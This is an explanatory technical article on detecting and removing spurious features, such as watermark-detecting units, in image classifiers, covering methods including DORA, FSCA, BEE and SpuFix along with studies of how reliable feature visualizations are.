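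Neither test identifies the units responsible. In ResNet18, an inspector can work this out exactly, because the head adds up weighted unit responses. If *x* is a clean photograph and *x′* its watermarked twin, the score for "carton" changes by

Δ*z* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (*h*ⱼ(*x′*) − *h*ⱼ(*x*))

where *h*ⱼ is the response of unit *j* and *w*ⱼ is its weight for "carton". The term for unit 154 is its share of the effect. If that term is small, the unit detects watermarks but contributes little to the carton error. The inspector should add up the terms for the whole group, because seven units might each have a modest effect and still change the prediction together.

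For units deeper in the network, an analyst can run the network on the watermarked image but replace a unit's response with its response to the clean image. If the prediction returns to normal, the watermark affects the prediction through that unit. If nothing changes, other units may be carrying the same information, so she should replace the responses of the whole group together before ruling any of them out.

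Newer work combines these steps in different orders. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) first shows that a network relies on a watermark, predicting "rook" whenever it is present, and then looks for the part of the representation that detects it. The detector it finds is a combination of units rather than a single unit, and its detections overlap well with the watermark's actual position (an overlap score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). *UNBOX* (2026) looks for reliance without using the training data or the internal activations. It generates images that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence and collects the words that describe them. If these images show only a typical background, the classifier probably relies on it, though an image generator might add details of its own.

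### What to do about a confirmed unit

An engineer training a new head can leave out the suspect units. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues tried this with DenseNet161 and a collection of photographs in 256 classes. They ranked the backbone's 2,204 features by sensitivity to Chinese characters and trained heads without the most sensitive ones. Leaving out 0.5% of the features (about 11) considerably reduced the new classifier's sensitivity to the characters, and leaving out up to 10% (about 220) reduced it further without a significant loss of accuracy. This method takes little effort and seems the best first choice when the backbone stays fixed, but the ranking requires a probe set, so it works only for an artifact the engineer has already identified.

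If the existing head has to stay, she can edit it. SpuFix, from Neuhaus and colleagues, removes the positive contributions of known spurious features from a class score:

*z′ₖ* = *zₖ* − Σ max(*α*ₗ, 0)

Here *α*ₗ is the contribution of spurious feature *l* to the score of class *k*. The feature can then no longer count in favour of the class, but it can still count against it. The edit requires no retraining, although finding the features and transferring the fix to another network both require training images. These are the results for four networks:

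| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spurious-feature score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained to resist adversarial examples | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| BEiT-L | 88.6% | 88.6% | 0.921 | 0.927 |

The large gain is for the network in which the researchers originally found the features. The others improve much less, so SpuFix reduces their reliance on them but is far from eliminating it. An inspector could make a similar edit to a unit such as 154 by setting its positive weights for "carton" to zero. This edit requires no data, though the inspector would need data to check whether it helped.

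Retraining can also change the backbone. The engineer might add watermarks to images of every class, so that they no longer predict the class, or give more weight to images in which the usual clue is missing. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that pulls together the average features of images with and without the unwanted attribute within each class. In the blond-hair test, this raised the new head's worst-group accuracy from 40.7% to 64.1%. In a separate ImageNet experiment with artificial watermarks, it improved accuracy by 23 points when the watermarks changed. The penalty needs labels for the unwanted attribute, and a probe could still recover the person's sex with 72.2% accuracy.

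Removing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. Li and colleagues found this with many existing methods, including ones designed to combat shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that any set of edited training images covers only some of the shortcuts in real data. So after a repair, the inspector should repeat the reliance tests for both the watermark and other known artifacts.

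Some repairs may help with faults that nobody has listed. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 kinds of spurious pattern to test large models that answer questions about images, and found that fine-tuning on synthetic examples also improved performance on patterns the examples didn't cover. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation*, fine-tuning on generated images raised accuracy on a set of difficult generated images from 93.5% to 100%, while ordinary test accuracy stayed at 99.7%. Success on generated images is weaker evidence that a repair works than success on real photographs with the same irrelevant features.

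If the training data is available, Bykov and colleagues suggest cleaning it by running the images through the network and removing those that excite a contaminated unit most. However, even a unit with an AUC of 0.94 would also select many clean images if watermarks were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images have a watermark, and that the unit's responses to clean and watermarked images follow two bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that catches 71 of the watermarked images would also catch about 495 clean ones, so only one in eight of the selected images would have a watermark. A person would have to check the selected images before deleting any, and the other 29 watermarked images would remain in the training set.

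## Whether synthetic inputs reveal how a unit treats real ones

Bykov and colleagues confirmed their watermark detectors with photographs, but an inspector can't do this for every unit. For the rest, she assumes that a unit's strongest possible input shows what the unit does on ordinary inputs. This assumption could fail in two ways. A unit that responds with 10 to a watermark might respond with 8 to cardboard, but its synthetic image would probably show only the watermark. The optimiser might also find a mixture of colours and textures that never occurs in photographs but excites the unit more than any photograph does.

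Bykov and colleagues concede that explaining a unit only by its strongest inputs may oversimplify it, since other features can excite the unit moderately or suppress it. They think the approach best suits units whose responses can't be negative, because a positive response then usually means that some pattern is present.

### Following the images through the network

If a synthetic image made for the "cat" output shows what that output responds to in photographs, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this on Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), using images made with the 2017 Fourier recipe. They made the images for output units because each has a known class, which determines the photographs to compare them with.

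They picked 10 classes at random and made 10 synthetic images for each. At every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the network's responses to two images, which is high if the same units respond strongly to both. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for photographs paired with a synthetic image of their class. They then put the results on a common scale:

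similarity = (*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

Here *s* is the correlation between photographs and synthetic images, *s*₀ is the correlation between photographs of different classes, and *s*₁ is the correlation between photographs of the same class. Suppose photographs of cats correlate at 0.40 with one another and at 0.30 with photographs of other things. A synthetic image of a cat that correlates at 0.31 with the cat photographs would score 0.1, meaning that it resembles them hardly more than photographs of other things do.

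Geirhos and colleagues used a sample of ImageNet's validation set because comparing every pair of photographs in it would have taken about 1,800 years. The similarity score for the synthetic images was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result, and they conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

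Similarity was low in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects, such as paws and wings. It was also low in the earliest layers, but that would be acceptable on its own, because a synthetic image can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. The rise in similarity in the last third of the layers is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the optimiser can hardly push up the score for "cat" without exciting some of the late features that feed into it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar responses in a late layer may arise in different ways.

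A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images failed simply because they were unfamiliar to the network. The researchers recalculated the two reference points with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes, and from NINCO, which contains only things outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were still much more alike than synthetic images and photographs had been. Unfamiliar subjects are therefore not enough to explain the failure, although the synthetic images may be further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

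The check may be stricter than DORA requires. It compares responses position by position, with 802,816 values in the largest layer, while DORA averages each channel over all positions. Photographs often have their subject near the centre, whereas synthetic images tend to repeat a pattern across the frame. This difference in layout could cause some of the mismatch. A check that used channel averages would be more relevant to DORA.

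But an image can pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its synthetic image shows a realistic cow in a field. The network would process this image much as it processes a photograph, and an inspector looking for spurious features would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

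The newer method VITAL should score better on this check almost by design, because it matches an image's responses to those of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of layers in ResNet-50 was enough to produce good images, so similarity in the blocks between them would be a fairer test. They also recognise that if many photographs of birds contain grass, matching all the responses would put grass into the image for a unit that detects beaks. They reduce this problem by weighting each response by its estimated relevance to the unit, so the result depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

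### What a maximum can guarantee

Better images could fix some of these faults, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies however well the optimiser works. They treat a unit as a function *f* that takes an image, made of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a response between 0 and 1. They suppose the inspector knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are. DORA collects less than this, because it makes no images for the lowest response.

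The inspector may use any rule to predict the unit's response to other images from these four facts. Geirhos and colleagues consider three meanings of "predict": giving the exact response to any new image, giving the response to within a chosen error, or saying only whether the response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Their proof uses a pair of very simple functions. To make them concrete, let *x* be the visibility of a watermark, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible), and take two units:

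*f*₁(*x*) = max(0, 2*x* − 1) and *f*₂(*x*) = min(1, 2*x*)

| Visibility of the watermark | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of *f*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response of *f*₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so the inspector would get the same four facts for each. Yet the responses differ at every point in between. At a visibility of 0.5, *f*₁ gives the lowest possible response and *f*₂ the highest. If the inspector predicts 0.5, she is wrong by 0.5 for both units, and any other prediction is further off for one of them. She can't even say whether the response is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. (The flat stretches contain several equally low or high points, but a slight tilt would remove these ties and hardly change the gap.)

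The general result has the same form. For any prediction rule and any unit *f*, there is another unit *f′* with the same four facts for which the rule is wrong somewhere by at least

(*f′*ₘₐₓ − *f′*ₘᵢₙ) / 2

An inspector who ignored the images and always guessed the midpoint would never be wrong by more than this, so the images do not improve the guarantee at all. A small neural network can compute both functions in the example exactly, which is why it doesn't help to know that *f* is part of a neural network. Geirhos and colleagues went through increasingly strong assumptions about the unit to see when a guarantee becomes possible:

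| What the inspector knows about the unit | Can she predict the response, exactly or approximately? | Can she tell if it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine (made up of straight pieces) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (it never changes direction as the inputs rise) | No | No |
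| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| There is a known limit on how fast it changes | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine with one input, or it is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no rule works for every unit of that kind. For convex units, the proven minimum error is a quarter of the range instead of half. The four facts completely determine some, but not all, affine units with several inputs.

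This is a worst-case result. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn, but they describe how often training produces units that an inspector would misjudge as an open problem. The argument is no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images, because two units can also share their top ten photographs and behave quite differently on the rest.

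An inspector looking for contamination may also need less than the theorem requires. In the example, she would correctly conclude that both units detect watermarks, and would misjudge only how visible the watermark has to be. A unit that responds almost as strongly to something else is more worrying, because the input that maximizes its response shows no sign of that other thing.

### How well people predict a unit's response

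Experiments with people give some idea of how useful synthetic images are in practice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested channels throughout Inception-V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN). In each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that excited the channel very strongly and one that excited it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. They were also shown nine reference images that excited the channel strongly and nine that excited it weakly, which were either synthetic or photographs from ImageNet.

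The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for synthetic references and 91% for photographs.

Experts on neural networks did no better than other people, which suggests that experience won't help an inspector much. Participants also did not do significantly better on channels chosen as especially easy to interpret than on random ones, so the result doesn't depend on which channels the researchers picked. The number of reference images mattered more. With a single strong reference image, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Bykov and colleagues made three to five images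 per unit, all for strong responses, so an inspector relying on those would have less information than most of the participants had.

The comparison with photographs counts less against synthetic images when the inspector has no dataset. The reference photographs came from ImageNet, as did the test photographs and the network's training data, so they probably contained whatever the channel had learned to detect. An inspector without the training data has no such collection. For CLIP's *Star Wars* unit, ImageNet photographs would have misled an inspector. Often the only realistic alternative to synthetic images is no images, and 82% is a large improvement on that.

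Supporters of synthetic images claim that these images separate the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it. Photographs that excite a feather detector also show beaks and sky, while a synthetic image might show only feathers. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of each photograph that strongly excited a channel. They placed a square patch on one copy where it reduced the response most, and on the other where it reduced the response least. Participants had to say which copy still excited the channel more.

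| Task | Synthetic references | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, 10 people, 18 references | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| The same task, 23 people, 18 references | 72% | 91% | Not reported |
| The same task, 23 people, one reference | About 65% | 73% | Not reported |
| Choose between two covered copies, 50 people per condition, nine references | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

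Synthetic images helped a little in the covering task, but no more than photographs did. Choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible was correct 63% of the time, without any references. This is disappointing for detecting contamination, because an inspector faces much the same task when deciding whether a unit responds to a carton or to the watermark on it. However, the patch had a fixed size and shape, so it might have covered the important feature only partly.

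Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which covers nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. They again used the task of choosing between two photographs. They left out synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they found no method they trusted for making them. For each of the other seven networks, photographs were more helpful than synthetic images. Synthetic images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs were still much more helpful.

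Poor settings are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers tuned the optimisation for each unit and ran it for at least 2,500 steps. They had found that settings chosen for Inception-V1 did not carry over to other networks, and that the best settings could differ between units in the same layer. DORA's searches used the same settings for every unit in a layer and ran for at most 512 steps.

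All these tests used photographs at the extremes of a unit's range, where the assumption is most likely to hold. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder by taking the strong photographs from around the 99th percentile, which still excited the unit more than nearly all others did. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references, and it also dropped sharply with photographic ones. So a person who has seen a unit's synthetic images can often recognise its very strongest inputs, but knows little about how the unit responds to the other 99% of inputs.

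A unit's synthetic image is more useful for finding watermark detectors than for judging what else a unit does. If fewer than one photograph in a hundred has a watermark, a good watermark detector should respond most strongly to exactly those photographs, and its synthetic image may represent them well. But the inspector couldn't tell from the image whether the unit also helps to recognise cardboard, so she wouldn't know what the network would lose if she removed it.

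User studies of newer methods don't show whether their images would do better on the harder prediction task. Görgün and colleagues assessed how interpretable VITAL's images are, and Zhou and colleagues had people rate how clearly images showed a shared concept. But an image can be clear and still give the wrong idea of a unit, as with the cow in the field. Repeating the prediction task with these methods would be more informative.

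### Whether DORA needs realistic images

DORA uses synthetic images both to help a person guess what a flagged unit detects and to calculate distances from the units' responses. The human experiments concern only the first use. Nobody looks at the images during the distance calculation, so they don't need to be understandable or realistic. They only need to excite the units in roughly the right proportions, because the distance depends on the angle between two sets of responses. Bykov and colleagues found that synthetic images produced responses far outside the natural range but preserved these angles well.

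DORA also works at the end of the backbone, in the part of the network where Geirhos and colleagues found the most similarity between synthetic images and photographs. Bykov and colleagues also ran the probe sets, so they did not rely on synthetic images to conclude that units detected watermarks. For at least one unit, ResNet18's unit 154, the synthetic image pointed to something the unit responds to in real pictures.

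These are good reasons not to dismiss DORA because of the sanity check, but Bykov and colleagues tested the angles only at the output layer of ResNet18, where synthetic images and photographs should agree most easily. Training pushes each output unit to respond to its own class and not to others, so both kinds of image should reflect that class. The units that DORA searches have no labels, and training may leave them responding to several things.

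The rise in similarity that Geirhos and colleagues measured doesn't fill this gap. They made their images for class outputs and then looked at earlier layers, while DORA makes images for the inner units. An image for an inner unit doesn't have to look like any class, so it may differ more from photographs. A direct test would repeat the angle comparison in ResNet18's 512-unit layer, using ImageNet photographs to measure the natural distances.

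Checking flagged units with photographs also catches only false alarms. If misleading synthetic images make a contaminated unit look ordinary, the detector doesn't flag it and the inspector never looks at it. The check also doesn't help if the detector flags a contaminated unit but the inspector dismisses it because its synthetic image looks harmless, as the images of three planted units did in the 2022 stripe test.

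### Using the images to explore

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, such as looking at photographs that excite the unit. They also ask anyone who proposes a new method of making synthetic images to run the sanity check on it.

*Probing the Probes* compares two ways of finding the direction in a layer's responses that stands for a concept such as "boat". One uses a classifier, and the other uses segmentations, which mark where the object is. Synthetic images for the classifier's directions contained more background, with more water around the boats and more road around the cars. This suggests that the classifier had picked up the surroundings. To confirm it, a researcher could measure how strongly each direction responds to boats on land and to water without boats.

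A synthetic image with marks that resemble Chinese characters is a good reason to build a probe set, but the inspector shouldn't report a watermark detector until she has tested the unit on it. She also shouldn't clear a unit just because its image looks innocent. Whoever controls a model can make these images misleading, so she should be especially careful with models from untrusted sources.

If she has no suitable photographs, as with private scans of a rare disease, she may have to act on a suspicion. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm the action could do. Leaving a suspect unit out of a new classifier probably does little harm, judging by the DenseNet161 experiment. Rejecting a whole model, or accusing its developer of planting something in it, would require better evidence than a synthetic image.

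## Contamination that a search for odd units misses

An outlier detector can only find contamination that is rare within a layer, as Bykov and colleagues acknowledge for DORA. The number of contaminated units at which detection fails depends on the detector, and we can calculate it for LOF.

### Seven contaminated units and thirty

With 20 neighbours, the setting that Bykov and colleagues used, the ten watermark units in the earlier example scored 1.55. The nearest ordinary units there were twice as far from the group as from one another. For a group of *g* units, up to 20, the same calculation counts *g* − 1 neighbours inside the group and 21 − *g* outsiders:

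LOF = [(*g* − 1) × 1 + (21 − *g*) × 2] / 20

For a group of seven, this gives (6 + 28) / 20 = 1.7, which could well put all seven near the top of the list. In a tight group of 30, all 20 neighbours of every watermark unit are also watermark units, so LOF compares contaminated units only with one another. They all score about 1, however far the group is from the rest of the layer.

Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) prove in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* that, when a cluster has the same average spacing as the ordinary points, LOF can pick it out only if the number of neighbours it uses is larger than the number of points in the cluster. *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data* (2023) uses the term *masking* for anomalies that hide one another in this way.

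More neighbours would help, but only up to a point:

| Contaminated units in the group | Score with 20 neighbours | Score with 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 15 | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A higher setting also makes small, harmless groups stand out. Ding and colleagues show that a small group of ordinary points can outscore a larger group of real outliers. With 20 neighbours, five units for musical instruments, equally far from everything else, would score 1.8, so an inspector would reach them before the 15 watermark units, which score 1.3. Once contamination covers most of a layer, the clean units become the odd ones.

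By this reasoning, the seven character detectors in ResNet18 should all have scored about 1.7, but LOF flagged only one of them, unit 154. The flagging fraction allowed only five or six units to be flagged, and the other detectors may have been closer to ordinary units.

### Mixed units and scattered features

A unit may respond to several unrelated things, such as cardboard and Chinese characters. DORA can hide this mix because it averages other units' responses over the unit's synthetic images. Suppose that three of five synthetic images show cardboard and two show characters. A unit that detects only watermarks might respond to them with 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, an average of 4. Its average would be the same if all five images contained faint characters and it responded to each with 4.

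Bykov and colleagues point out that a mixed unit can produce widely varying responses, but their distance measure uses only the average response. An inspector has already computed the individual responses, so she could also check how much they vary.

But she can't recover a pattern that never appears in the images. If each random start had a one-in-five chance of producing characters, a set of five images would contain none about a third of the time, and a set of three about half the time.

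Mixed units seem to be common. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of FALCON, an earlier labelling method, observed that many neurons respond to several distinct concepts. Only about 20% of neurons met their criteria for being explainable, but that figure depends on the criteria, so the other 80% aren't necessarily all mixtures.

In the opposite case, a feature is spread across so many units that no single unit shows it. Suppose a watermark raises the response of each of 100 units by a fifth of that unit's standard deviation. Each unit alone would separate watermarked images from clean ones with an AUC of only 0.56, barely better than guessing. But if the units vary independently, the sum of their responses would have an AUC of 0.92. The head computes weighted sums like this, so a class score could depend heavily on the watermark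 even if every unit's synthetic image showed only ordinary features such as fur or wheels.

A *sparse autoencoder* may help with both problems. This auxiliary network learns a large collection of directions **d**ⱼ in a layer and approximates the layer's responses as

**h** ≈ Σⱼ *aⱼ* **d**ⱼ

where only a few of the *aⱼ* differ from zero for any one image. Each direction can involve many units, so a scattered watermark might get a feature of its own. A unit that mixes cardboard with characters could contribute to two separate features. The tests by Zhou and colleagues support this, since such features showed a clear concept far more often than ordinary neurons did.

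But an autoencoder normally needs data, because it learns the directions from the network's responses to many inputs. An inspector could try training one on responses to noise or synthetic images, but it would learn whatever patterns those inputs produce. If the inspector used substitute photographs without watermarks, nothing in them would lead the autoencoder to learn a watermark feature. Sparse features are promising, but so far they don't help much without suitable data.

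### Units that respond alike can do different things

Even a complete account of what every unit responds to would leave open what the network does with those responses. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this in simple linear networks with two layers of weights:

**ŷ** = *W*₂*W*₁**x**

The hidden units' responses are **h** = *W*₁**x**. For any invertible matrix *Q*, we can replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so the network gives the same outputs, but its hidden responses are now *Q***h**. A feature that one unit represented may now be spread across the whole layer. Conversely, two networks with identical hidden responses can give different outputs if their second layers differ.

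The proofs cover linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a network that sets negative responses to zero. They trained it on handwritten digits and adjusted its 1,024 hidden units' responses to 1,024 training images until a plot of the responses looked like two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

This work compares whole layers, while DORA compares units within one layer, but the same caution applies. Two units at distance 0 respond alike, yet the head might give one a positive weight for "carton" and the other a negative weight. Two units that look unrelated might both raise the "carton" score. Finding a unit that detects watermarks doesn't establish that the network relies on it.

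Ordinary training does not usually produce patterns unrelated to the task, such as the elephant. Before the adjustment, the digit network's responses had a structure that reflected the task. Braun and colleagues prove that, in their linear networks, the solutions least sensitive to random errors in the weights always have such a structure. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't guarantee this structure. Neither does good performance on new data, so a high test score is little reason to trust a map of a layer's units.

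### Looking for pairs that should not match

An inspector can look for units that are unexpectedly similar to each other, instead of units that resemble nothing else. In ResNet18, Bykov and colleagues found a small distance between the activation vectors of the outputs for "broom" and "safe". The two objects look nothing alike, so one would expect the vectors to be at right angles. The researchers examined four photographs that excite both outputs, and all four had watermarks.

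An outlier detector could easily miss this, because each of the two outputs has a close neighbor. Only someone who knows what the outputs are supposed to mean can see the mismatch. Bykov and colleagues found the link using natural photographs, so their detection was not data-free.

*Function-Semantic Contrast Analysis* (FSCA), which two of DORA's authors and a colleague published in 2023, turns this idea into a systematic search. It takes five steps:

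1. Measure how differently each pair of outputs behaves. The developers used the natural, pairwise Extreme-Activation distance, with ten photographs per output, each the strongest of a block of 5,000.
2. Measure how far apart the two class names are in meaning, using the Wu-Palmer distance in WordNet.
3. Replace each distance with its percentile among all pairs, because the two measures have different scales.
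4. Subtract the behavioural percentile from the semantic one. A pair at 0.02 for behaviour and 0.90 for meaning scores 0.88, and the possible scores run from −1 to 1.
5. Keep only the pairs that behave most alike, sort them by score, and have a person look at the photographs they share.

Widespread contamination can make this search easier because it creates many suspicious pairs. The developers found 21 outputs in GoogLeNet that detect Chinese watermarks with an AUC above 0.9, which form 210 pairs, and 22 in DenseNet-161, which form 231. Both groups are just large enough for LOF with 20 neighbours to miss them if their members are close together. However, these outputs also respond to their own classes, so they might not form a tight group.

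The developers then checked how many of these known pairs FSCA ranked highly. They considered only the 2.5% of pairs that behaved most alike, which is about 12,500 of the 499,500 pairs in each network:

| Pairs inspected, from the top | Known watermark pairs in GoogLeNet (of 210) | Known watermark pairs in DenseNet-161 (of 231) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 38 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 52 | 42 |

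The search does far better than chance, since 10,000 pairs chosen at random from all 499,500 would include only four or five known pairs. But the comparison of meanings accounts for little of the result in the last row. Ten thousand is 80% of the pairs that passed the behaviour filter, so a random 80% of them would have contained about 42 of GoogLeNet's 52. The top of the list, where a person would start, contained eight known pairs for one network and none for the other. Still, an inspector doesn't need to find every pair, because one clear example is enough to suggest a probe set, which can then identify the other affected classes.

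A practical search of DenseNet-161 looked more promising. The developers limited it to the closest 1% of pairs and examined the 1,000 with the highest scores, which took about three hours. They attributed 32% of these pairs to objects that often appear together, 12.3% to shared backgrounds such as snow, and 2.6% to a shared unnatural factor. Most of the rest had a legitimate visual resemblance. This time the list included classes linked by watermarks, among them "safe", "apron", "carton" and "swab".

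The search also found links that nobody had reported. "Diaper" and "rocking chair" behaved alike because many training photographs of rocking chairs include a child, and ImageNet has no class for children. When the developers pasted a child onto a picture of a chair, the prediction shifted towards "rocking chair". Another pair, "reel" and "coho" (a kind of salmon), was linked because fishermen appear in the training photographs of both. The network confidently labelled a picture of a fisherman without any fish as a fish.

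"Diaper" and "rocking chair" scored only 0.35. Because the search covered only the 1% of class pairs closest in behaviour, this pair's semantic percentile must have been about 0.35, so nearly two-thirds of all class pairs are further apart in meaning. WordNet groups human-made objects together, which makes many absurd links look moderately reasonable, and a link between a broom and a safe would look reasonable for the same reason.

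FSCA compares pairs of classes, so it misses a watermark that only one class depends on. It would also give a low score to two kinds of fish that both depend on fishermen, because their names are close in meaning. And because it ranks pairs by percentile, it flags some pairs even in a clean network.

Comparing meanings requires only class names and WordNet, but the published results also depend on ImageNet photographs. An inspector without data could use the synthetic distance instead, though it agrees less well with the meanings of class names and would probably produce more false mismatches. The published FSCA results do not include a test of this substitution.

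Units inside the network are harder still, because someone has to label them first. Automatic labels can mislead. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects cartons but could be labeled "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. Their method pairs each photograph that activates a unit with a similar one that doesn't, then removes what the two have in common before choosing a label. This improved the labels, but it requires a collection of photographs and an image-text model such as CLIP.

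### Looking for concepts near a class's weights

BEE, introduced in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024), also uses meaning, but it compares classes with words for other things instead of with other classes. It uses CLIP, which represents pictures and text as vectors in a shared *embedding space* and places a picture close to words that describe it. A linear classifier built on CLIP has a weight vector for each class in the same space. If the weight vector for "fire truck" ends up close to the word "firemen", the classifier has probably learned to treat firefighters as evidence of a fire truck.

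BEE first sets each class's weights to the embedding of the class name, then trains them on labelled examples. It collects candidate concepts from captions of the training images and removes those that belong to a class. For class *k* and concept *c*, the score is

*s* = **w***ₖ* · *M*(*c*) − min over all classes *j* of **w***ⱼ* · *M*(*c*)

where *M*(*c*) is the concept's embedding. If "firemen" has a similarity of 0.30 with "fire truck" and 0.05 with the least similar class, it scores 0.25 for "fire truck". A word that is equally similar to every class scores 0. With 1,000 classes, however, a concept could be close to 999 of them and still score highly for all 999, because the formula subtracts only the lowest similarity.

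The method then sorts the scores for each class and draws a straight line from the highest to the lowest. It keeps the concepts that score above the point where the curve falls furthest below this line. Because BEE examines the weights for a whole class, it doesn't matter whether one unit or 100 carry the feature, or how many other classes share the fault.

BEE is not data-free, however:

| What BEE uses | Purpose |
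|---|---|
| Labelled training examples | Training the linear classifier |
| Labelled validation examples | Deciding when to stop training and which version to keep |
| Captions of the training images, or the texts themselves | Supplying candidate concepts |
| An embedding model with a text encoder | Putting weights and concepts in the same space |
| A language model, WordNet or both | Removing concepts that belong to a class |

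BEE does not need counterexamples. Many other methods look for validation images that the classifier gets wrong, such as a waterbird on land, and fail if the collection has none. BEE trains its own classifier, so an inspector learns more from it about a dataset than about a network she has downloaded. With a linear head built on CLIP, she could apply BEE's scoring formula to the head's weights and a general list of words without any images, but Păduraru and colleagues did not test this.

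To check the concepts BEE found for ImageNet, they generated 1,000 images for each of several prompts and verified by hand that the images matched:

| Animal in the image | Added concept | Animal recognised without it | Animal recognised with it | Images assigned to the suspected class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Mexican hairless dog | A man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
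| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

The peafowl result is striking, because a crowded picture alone wouldn't explain why the classifier chose "fire truck" so consistently. The other two results are less clear, because a newspaper may well contain a crossword and shrimp look rather like lobster. The effect also depends on how the pictures were made. With 40 images from ChatGPT-4o, half of them with a firefighter, accuracy on the peafowl fell from 100% to 50%.

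Păduraru and colleagues ran the same pictures through many other ImageNet networks and concluded that the problem is general, but their full results vary widely. With firemen present, ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the peafowl using its original published weights and 80.1% using a later set. EfficientNetV2-S, a newer network, recognised 98.3%. A concept that BEE finds in one classifier is therefore worth testing in another, but it is not evidence that the other has the same fault.

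A training experiment gives better evidence that the concepts matter, because it includes a control. Păduraru and colleagues removed every counterexample from three datasets, so that, for instance, all waterbirds appeared on water and all landbirds on land. They then trained classifiers with a penalty that pushes each class's weights to be equally similar to the concepts BEE had found. These are the accuracies on the worst-performing group:

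| Dataset | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | Penalty with random concepts | Penalty with BEE's concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.2% | 38.9% | 46.6% | 57.9% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 9.6% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| CivilComments (offensive comments) | 18.6% | 18.7% | 19.1% | 31.3% |

BEE's concepts helped far more than random ones on Waterbirds and CivilComments, so BEE had identified something the classifiers were using. They made almost no difference on CelebA, where the classifier still misclassified about nine in ten examples in the worst group.

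BEE also works on text. In a classifier of chest X-ray reports, it found a link between the phrase "chest examination" and the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every report lowered the classifier's detection rate for abnormal reports by 2.2%. The effect is small, but the phrase gives no information about whether the patient is ill.

The search takes fairly little compute once the captions exist. Preparing ImageNet took 12 hours on one graphics card, and training the linear classifier then took about two minutes per embedding model.

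BEE can find only concepts in its candidate list, which comes from captions, and Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captions usually leave out some of what is in a picture. If no caption mentioned the characters printed across the carton photographs, BEE would have no watermark concept to score. They also warn that fine, pixel-level cues may disappear in the embedding space, so a backdoor trigger made of faint noise could be missing from both the captions and the embeddings.

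## Testing a classifier for backdoors by optimising inputs or features

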